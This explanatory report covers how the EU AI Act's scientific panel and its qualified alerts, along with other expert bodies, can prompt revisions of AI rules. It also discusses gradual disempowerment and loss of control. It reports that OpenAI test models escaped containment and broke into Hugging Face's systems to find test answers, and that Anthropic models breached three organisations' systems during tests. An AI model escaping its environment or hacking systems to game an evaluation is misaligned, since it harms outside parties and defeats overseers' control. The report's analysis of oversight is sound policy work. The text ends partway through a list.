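# Scientific panels and expert alerts as triggers for revising AI rules

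## What does it mean for experts to trigger a change in AI rules?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence depend on outside knowledge, since few officials have built such systems and the companies that build them have a stake in what the law requires. Several governments and international organisations have therefore set up expert bodies, standing groups of specialists who advise but cannot make rules. The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, its members advise on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and can alert regulators to large-scale risks. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. According to the UN, the panel's products are annual reports and "thematic briefs", short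 papers on one emerging issue. Some countries also run AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks.

These bodies exist in the hope that people who follow the technology closely will spot a new danger early, and that lawmakers will then change the rules to meet it. The rule change is the doubtful step, because an authority can lawfully do nothing even after receiving a careful, well-founded warning.

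### What the rules fix, and how they go out of date

An AI rule has to specify something an official can check, often a numerical threshold that determines which companies have which duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state, found that AI thresholds have mostly been based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The EU AI Act's threshold is $10^{25}$, and it applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most capable, and the model's provider takes on extra duties to deal with "systemic risk", the Act's term for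 large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) put the reduction at a factor of 3 to 60 per year. A model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train in August 2024 would take about $10^{24}$ two years later at the slow end of that range, and fewer than $10^{22}$ at the fast end. In either case, it would fall below the threshold while being just as capable. Regulators can infer from these estimates that the threshold should be lowered, but the range is too wide to give them much idea of how far.

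The threshold also misses what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds that all of them count training computation and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses each time it runs. A developer can therefore get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, without moving any closer to the threshold. This doesn't make thresholds a mistake, since most risks vary continuously and any threshold will be a compromise, but somebody has to keep revising them.

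Article 5 of the AI Act takes another approach and lists banned practices, including AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions and the indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Legislators extended the list in July 2026, a little under two years after the Act came into force. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes the additions, which ban systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. Neither abuse was new when legislators added it. If a list's drafters don't anticipate an abuse, the list doesn't cover it until someone adds it.

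Annex III of the Act has the same weakness. It lists, by area, uses that the Act permits but treats as high-risk, such as AI in hiring. A new use may appear in a listed area or in one the annex doesn't cover.

Some proposals would go further and fix how a system must behave even when its user asks for something else. For example, an AI agent might have to refuse an order to break the law. The closest rule in the AI Act is a clause added with the new image bans (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a system's design makes the forbidden images a foreseeable result, the provider can keep it on the market only with safeguards that reliably prevent them, taking foreseeable misuse into account. In practice, the system has to refuse some users. Such rules become outdated as systems become more capable. In September 2026, the UN panel left open whether today's safeguards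 will still work once AI agents "can understand them and plan around them" (Hindustan Times, *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). A rule about refusing users also doesn't cover conduct that no user requested.

### What a warning can lead to

An expert who thinks one of these rules is out of date can hope for one of five results, listed here from weakest to strongest.

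1. Public information. The experts publish, anyone can read the result, and nobody has to do anything. The UN panel's first thematic brief, which Common Dreams, a US news site, covered on its release in September 2026, belongs here.

2. An investigation of one company. The EU panel can send a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers of such models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. One of those powers is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers.

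3. Reclassification of a model. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert, that a model below $10^{25}$ operations nevertheless has capabilities or an impact equal to those above it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the wording. The provider then carries the systemic-risk duties, and every other provider's position stays as it was.

4. Amendment of an annex or a threshold. The Commission changes the number or the list for everyone, through a delegated act: a measure that alters specified parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects.

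5. A new statute. Only a legislature can do this, and it can reach dangers that no existing annex mentions. The EU's 2026 amendments took this form. Ministers approved them on 29 June, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates their entry into force to 27 July.

Investigation and reclassification apply the existing rules to one firm or one model. They are useful when the rules are sound and someone has escaped them. A new kind of harm may require changing the rules themselves, which takes an amendment or a new statute.

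Lawmakers can change AI rules without using the procedure designed for amending them. The digital rights group EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed in the new image bans "through the wrong process" when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of bans. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but objects to the method.

### Triggers and advice

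A trigger is a legal arrangement under which an expert finding requires an authority to do something, usually by a deadline. A finding that the authority may ignore is advice, no matter how eminent the experts are.

Under Article 90, the panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" then use its powers. A qualified alert is therefore advice, although its form and addressee are fixed. Article 90 itself sets no deadline for the Commission to decide anything.

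The word "shall" in a law does not necessarily give experts the power to trigger a change. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary", but the Commission judges when that is. The version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which predates the 2026 amendments, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the banned practices need changing. Experts who found something alarming a month after one review would have no right under that article to bring the next one forward. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert working group on 18 September 2026 to recommend, within two months, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. The experts must meet that deadline, but the legislature remains free to ignore their recommendations.

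A duty to respond is stronger than plain advice but weaker than a trigger, because the authority must either act or give reasons for not acting. Suppose a panel finds that models trained with $10^{24}$ operations can now do everything that worried the drafters of the systemic-risk rules. If the finding is advice, the Commission can set it aside without explanation. With a duty to respond, it can still leave the compute threshold unchanged but has to explain why. With a trigger, it has to propose a lower threshold within, say, six months.

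The case for triggers rests on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. An authority with a free choice will often wait, because the harm from a premature rule shows up at once and the harm from a late one does not. According to the summary in UN India's *AI explained*, the UN panel warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that the window for effective global governance is open but may not stay open for long. A trigger settles in advance how much evidence is enough. The drawbacks are that appointed experts gain real power over the agenda of elected lawmakers, their mistakes acquire legal force, and lobbyists have more reason to target them.

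### Gradual disempowerment and loss of control

How well expert alerts work depends partly on what the experts are looking for. One such risk is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation, without any single takeover. The idea in this form comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons why large institutions serve people fairly well at present. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to keep them alive and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this second reason matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people. AI that does the same work better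 or more cheaply would remove that need.

In the economy, the mechanism works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so firms make what people want because people have money from work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes mainly to workers. A firm that insists on human decisions falls behind one that doesn't, so good intentions at any single firm change little. The paper distinguishes a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, from a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome could look like a boom in the usual statistics.

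Culture has always needed people to carry it, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems produce, select and consume much of what circulates. An early example, which did little actual harm, is "Sydney", the volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character.

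States need their citizens' taxes and their service in the police and army. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if a government gets its income from AI profits and automates its security forces.

These pressures reinforce one another, and relieving one can increase another. For example, a country where AI does most paid work might tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Nobody would have become poor, elections would still take place, and every AI system would do what its owner asked. But citizens would have lost their bargaining power, because they would depend on the state for income and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

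All this is an argument from incentives and historical parallels, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some force, because although the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't rely on sudden leaps in ability, it still needs AI to become competitive with people in almost every social role. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment within individual conversations with AI and treats the Kulveit scenario as related but more permanent and structural. Kulveit and colleagues raise the question of whether anyone could measure the large-scale version, and it remains open.

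Loss of control is a narrower idea. Hindustan Times reports that the UN panel uses the term for cases where people can't dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, says three conditions together could cause it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, every system may be following its instructions. The two ideas overlap, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as often gradual, a build-up of local and frequently sensible decisions to delegate. For a regulator, the practical difference is whether there is a particular system to stop.

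In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. According to the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. It published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, released their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine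 only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's report showed that it had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant.

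People eventually stopped the models, but the UN panel says this is no assurance that anyone can do so reliably. An incident like this gives experts something definite to report, with a company, dates and logs. A qualified alert has to name a contact at the provider of the model concerned, which would have been simple here. It is hard to see whom an expert would name in an alert about the country that depends on its AI taxes.

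## How does the EU scientific panel's qualified alert work?

Article 68 of the AI Act sets up the scientific panel, Article 90 lets it send qualified alerts, and Articles 91 to 94 cover what the Commission may then do to a model's provider and what rights the provider has. The Commission gives the working detail in two implementing regulations, which specify how an EU law will operate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works and how the AI Office handles an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations and the proceedings that can end in a fine. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models only began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the procedure is very new.

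### Who can start an alert, and on what grounds

Under the 2025 regulation, any panel member may "at any time decide to prepare qualified alerts" without waiting for the AI Office to ask. Article 68 of the AI Act also forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels for people outside the panel. Employees and contractors of a provider can report anonymously to the AI Office through a whistleblower tool. A downstream provider, which builds its own AI system on another firm's model, can complain that the firm has broken its duties. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. An academic who neither works for such a provider nor builds on its model therefore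 can't use any of the three to report a breach of those duties. If they find something alarming in the model, the obvious route is to persuade a panel member to raise it.

Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Those conditions determine whether a model counts as one with systemic risk.

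"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the risk ground is narrow in other respects. The risk has to be concrete, come from a particular model, and be on a scale that concerns the EU as a whole. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include reasonably foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". A panel that feared such harm but couldn't yet connect it to a particular model would struggle to use the risk ground.

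The classification ground depends on Article 51, under which a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes these capabilities above the $10^{25}$ threshold. The European Commission notes in its published answers on the Act that the models that qualify may change over time. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and with that notification it may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

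The presumption does not apply to models below the threshold, so somebody has to make the case for classifying them. Suppose a developer trains a model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 40% of the threshold, and outside tests suggest that it performs as well as models above the threshold. The Commission can still classify the model as equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) gives the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users as examples of these criteria. The panel can use an alert to bring such a model to the Commission's attention.

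Read literally, this part of the classification ground is circular, because a model meets the equivalence condition only once the Commission has decided that it does, and an alert is then unnecessary. Under the more sensible wording on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, the panel may issue an alert when it suspects that a model meets the criteria that would lead to classification.

An alert must state its reasons, describe the facts, identify a contact point at the provider, and give any other information the panel thinks relevant, including what it gathered itself. The wording is flawed here too, because Article 90 requires the contact point of the provider of a model "with systemic risk", and a classification alert will often concern a model that doesn't yet have that status.

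### How many members it takes

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all the panel's members, which is at least 31 of 60, even if some don't vote. If 40 members took part and 30 voted in favour, the alert would fail. The European Commission allowed at most three experts of any one nationality when it chose the panel, so any 31 members must include people from at least eleven countries.

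| What members want | Members needed, out of 60 | Who decides next | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside parties | 3 | The Chair, who may ask the Secretariat to organise it | None |
| A request for information from a provider | 20, acting through a rapporteur | The AI Office, then the Commission | Two weeks from a complete request |
| A qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert |

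Three members can request a hearing, but the Chair can decide not to pass the request on to the Secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Commission appoints the Chair from among the members after the panel recommends someone. One advantage of hearings over the other two steps in the table is that the Secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

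The figure of 31 could be easier to reach than it looks. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. Those rules determine whether the panel can use this method for alerts. The 2025 regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the rules on a public website, but the panel's page, which the Commission last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't include them.

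### The two-week clock

The panel sends an alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides, and can later correct, modify or withdraw it there. The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93. The 2025 regulation added this deadline, which is not in Article 90. It is the firmest obligation in the procedure, but the regulation sets no consequence for missing it.

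The AI Office has two weeks to decide, counted from when it receives the complete alert. At any time before it decides, it may ask the panel for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. For example, if an alert arrives on day 0, the AI Office asks a question on day 13, and the panel answers ten days later, the alert becomes complete on day 23 and the deadline is day 37. If the question had only paused the two-week period, the deadline would have been day 24. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

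Some of this is harmless, since an alert about a frontier model may well be unclear in places and two weeks is short for a technical file. But the AI Office decides what counts as complete, so it also controls how strict the deadline is.

### What the Commission may do with an alert

Before the Commission uses any of its powers on an alert, it has to inform the AI Board, where the member states' representatives sit.

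The mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline for the reply, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a less formal exchange with the provider.

The AI Office can also test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can demand access to source code, to the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees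 have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. It may appoint panel members as evaluators directly, while other experts have to go through a selection procedure.

The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the law already classifies it as having systemic risk. The model in the example, at 40% of the threshold, would not qualify, so the Commission would first have to designate it using documents and outside tests. The AI Office might instead evaluate the model for compliance, arguing that its capabilities already put its provider under the stricter duties. The $10^{25}$ threshold creates only a presumption, so a smaller model can in principle have high-impact capabilities too.

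The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the separate procedure for designation. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. Article 52 also has an untidy cross-reference. It mentions only alerts on the risk ground, although the classification ground is the one about designation. This probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model without an alert.

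According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must be based on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter finished.

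Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a single penalty.

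The Commission can fine a provider only for conduct that the Act lists, such as misleading the Commission or refusing access to a model. If a model is dangerous but its provider has broken no rule, an alert about it can't lead directly to a fine. It also can't lead directly to an urgent interim order, the fastest remedy in the 2026 regulation, which can keep a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. Such an order requires at least a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

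If the Commission launches a measure, the Secretariat appoints three panel members in consultation with the Chair to advise the Commission on what to adopt. One is the rapporteur, who leads the work and reports on it, and the other two are contributors.

All of these powers are optional, because Article 90 uses the word "may". The 2025 regulation confirms this, since the AI Office closes the alert if it decides against any measure. Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which sounds like more than advice, but a recital explains a law and doesn't override its articles.

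### Getting evidence out of a company

Panel members can read published research and test publicly available models, but they depend on the AI Office for information held inside companies, such as safety tests or incident logs. Recital 163 of the Act gives this limited access as the reason the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

A rapporteur makes the request, with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel's members (20 out of 60). It has to show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that the panel is asking for no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and this period restarts in the same way as for an alert. Even if the AI Office agrees, the regulation provides only that the Office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to issue.

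The need for a rapporteur is a larger obstacle than the 20 signatures. Members can begin an alert on their own initiative, but they can't appoint a rapporteur. One article of the 2025 regulation says the Commission chooses the rapporteur in consultation with the Chair, while another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat. On a strict reading of either article, 20 members who are convinced that a company is hiding something can't make a formal request unless the Commission or its Secretariat has first appointed one of them as rapporteur.

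If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them, for a limited time and after the rapporteur has explained how the three will keep them confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the people voting for it would not have seen the documents and would be relying on the three experts' account. Those three would also have to be careful about what they repeated, because the Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks confidentiality.

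The AI Office can take two weeks to handle an information request and another two to handle an alert, even if neither period restarts. Those four weeks don't include the time the provider needs to answer or the panel needs to draft and vote. If the AI Office declares an alert incomplete because it lacks details from inside the company, the panel may have to ask the AI Office for help getting them, and the alert's two weeks won't start until the AI Office has them.

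In practice, the panel can avoid much of this procedure when the AI Office cooperates. In autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The formal procedure matters most when the panel and the AI Office disagree about whether there is a problem, which is also when the panel's dependence on the AI Office is most awkward.

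### Closing an alert without giving reasons

The 2025 regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons to a national market surveillance authority (a body that checks products on sale) when it refuses the authority the panel's help, and to the panel when it finds the panel's information request unnecessary or disproportionate. The regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, even if 31 experts voted for it.

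The AI Office has to report regularly to the AI Board on the scientific panel's information requests and how the Office decided them. For alerts, it has to inform the Board before it launches a measure. If it launches none, neither Article 90 nor the 2025 regulation requires it to tell the member states that there was an alert.

Other participants have stronger rights than the panel. Under the 2026 regulation, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see much of the file. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, the Act also gives model providers the procedural rights that businesses have under EU market surveillance law. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them. The regulation doesn't give the panel a similar right, even when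 its alert led to the proceedings.

The public may never learn that an alert existed. The 2025 regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the members' names and declarations, the rules of procedure, the outcome of hearings, and the "opinions or recommendations" the panel gives in carrying out its tasks. It doesn't list alerts or the AI Office's decision to close one. An alert could arguably count as an opinion, since alerting is among the panel's tasks in Article 68, but the regulation gives alerts a separate chapter and a secure channel. Even published opinions must leave out trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests".

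Outsiders can see the results of some alerts more easily than others. If an alert leads the Commission to designate a model, the model appears on a public list of models with systemic risk, although the list need not mention the alert. If the AI Office closes the alert, there may be no public trace. So although the Commission's news items up to late November 2026 mention no alert, the panel may still have sent one.

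The 2026 regulation keeps the panel's internal documents and correspondence out of the file that an accused company can inspect, although the Commission may still use what it needs from them to prove an infringement. This secrecy lets panel members write frankly about a powerful company with less fear of its lawyers.

### The reasons given for these limits

The recitals of the 2025 regulation give reasons for some of the limits. An alert requires a majority because of its "relevance and possible implications" for the provider. Information requests are limited to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and to keep data secure.

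The majority rule stops a few members with a grievance from starting a process that can end with a company withdrawing its main product. That concern is fair, but the AI Office has to approve starting the process anyway. An alert binds nobody and may never become public, so unless it leaks, the provider risks little until the AI Office acts.

Only three members may read a company's documents, to protect trade secrets. Trade secrets don't explain why the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons, because it must give reasons when it refuses an information request, which involves the same secrets. The recitals don't justify the difference. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to the AI Office, as the "may" in Article 90 does, since the Commission has to defend any measure it takes and shouldn't have to act on a suspicion it doesn't share. But that argument doesn't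 show why the AI Office shouldn't have to briefly explain its decision to the panel in writing.

The payment rules are a less obvious limit on alerts. The Commission pays members who serve as rapporteur or contributor on tasks "requested by the AI Office", but not for alerts they start themselves. Most members work in academia, and to produce an alert they would have to gather evidence, draft a reasoned document and persuade 30 colleagues in their own time. Paying only for requested work keeps the budget predictable and gives members no financial motive to raise alerts, though the recitals mention neither reason. It also limits the panel's paid work to questions the AI Office already has.

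The panel could fix some of this through its rules of procedure, because the 2025 regulation lets it add more specific procedures for issuing alerts. For example, it might set a deadline for voting on a draft or let dissenting members attach their views. A rule requiring the AI Office to explain each closure would be harder to adopt. The panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but the Secretariat must propose and agree to them, and the AI Office is half of the Secretariat.

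## What has the EU scientific panel done since its appointment in June 2026?

By late November 2026 the panel had met at least three times and had helped the AI Office write questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There is no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert. The Commission initiated nearly all of the panel's publicly recorded work, and it was already looking into the incidents the panel worked on in the autumn.

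### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission invited experts to apply on 16 June 2025 and closed the call on 14 September. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of every AI provider, and 80% of the seats were for people from the EU or the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members and an Advisory Forum, a larger body in which companies, civil society groups and academics advise on the Act as a whole.

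Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticized the national quotas before the panel was appointed, in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He blamed the member states, which had to approve the 2025 regulation and used that power to secure a seat each. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have someone ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to use an exception in the rules, under which a country gets its seat only if a candidate meets the criteria and the panel still covers the necessary fields. He also argued that the panel needed independent evaluators, who test AI companies' models from the outside.

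The Commission's published membership list partly shows whether its geographic rules kept stronger candidates off the panel. All 27 member states have a member, so the Commission did not use the exception that let it leave a seat unfilled. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have three members, the most the rules allow. Ten members come from outside the EU and EFTA, two fewer than the maximum, so the rule reserving 80% of seats for EU and EFTA candidates probably kept nobody out. The requirement for a member from each member state and the limit of three per country may have excluded some candidates. The Commission says it considered geographic balance "besides ensuring top-tier expertise", but it hasn't said whether it passed over stronger candidates to achieve it.

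Zenner got much of what he wanted on evaluators. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. Both organisations test advanced models that other companies build. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair.

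### Ties to companies and to the Commission

Under the 2025 regulation quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, a panel member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during the two-year term. Members also sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest.

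The rule concerns present ties, so former employees can join, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. The quoted words also mention only the member's own job and contracts, not those of the member's employer. This matters for evaluators, who can often test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. METR, for example, analysed the July break-in at OpenAI's request, and the panel has since helped the AI Office question OpenAI about such incidents. These ties are a good reason to read the declarations, but they needn't bias anyone, and a panel without evaluators would lose some of the outsiders who know these models best.

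When enforcement began, the business news site Verdict reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become "Lead Scientific Adviser", but it didn't specify whether the title belongs to the panel or to the AI Office. Abate was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November. If he advises the AI Office directly, he may have to vote on an alert that the office will then judge. The ban on taking instructions would still apply to him, but the independence rule would not cover his ties to the Commission, because it concerns only ties to AI providers.

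### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office had a little over 140 staff in June 2026, more than 40 of them working on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission had since added 38 people to monitor AI companies. That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the policy group Pour Demain that the office will need at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. For an office this small, 60 outside experts are a large addition, even if they work only part-time.

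The Commission knew about the summer's incidents before it had the power to demand answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had informed them privately before going public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's private notice came a day or so before its public disclosure at most, since it went public the day after it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models.

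The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it first used them later that month to send two groups of information requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data, and covered the missing summaries and copyright. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

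Sources also differ on the number of recipients. Borak reports more than 30 companies in total across the US, Europe and Asia, while Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of about ten companies in the security group and about 20 in the copyright group. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes these remarks, in which she also confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work because, she said, the models are now so advanced that they are increasingly hard to assess.

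The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had judged these insufficient (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

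Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. They argue that it applies to models on the market and that its research exemption protects models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

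This reading is sensible but awkward. It means that the Act covers a company's precautions during a test only after they have failed, unless it already covers them because of the company's models on the market. A qualified alert about a model that its developer is still testing would face the same objection, and no court has yet ruled on that objection.

There is no public sign that the Commission had gone beyond information requests by late November. Some campaigners find this too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA ask the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be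 able to check claims about computing power and test results.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin on 14 October that outside review of models shouldn't slow developers so much that they fall behind malicious users, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

### The October and November meetings

Virkkunen called the special meeting of 9 October. The panel discussed loss-of-control incidents and two technical developments: the monitorability of models, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Virkkunen's opening remarks covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico.

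Punto Informatico also reports that the AI Office sent its information requests on the panel's advice. The Commission says only that the panel has contributed questions since 9 October, more than six weeks after the first requests went out. Those questions went into requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question may have come from the panel, which had the topic on its October agenda, but the Commission hasn't identified which questions the panel contributed.

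The question about every breach is probably the most useful of these, because a complete answer would include any incidents the companies had kept to themselves as well as those in the news, which the Commission already knew about. However, the companies could only report breaches they had noticed.

The panel's leaders spent part of November meeting the Act's other advisory bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës spoke to the Advisory Forum on the 16th and joined a discussion at the AI Board on the 18th about how the three bodies could work together. On 23 November the full panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office reported on its enforcement so far and on the subjects where it wanted scientific help. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

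- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
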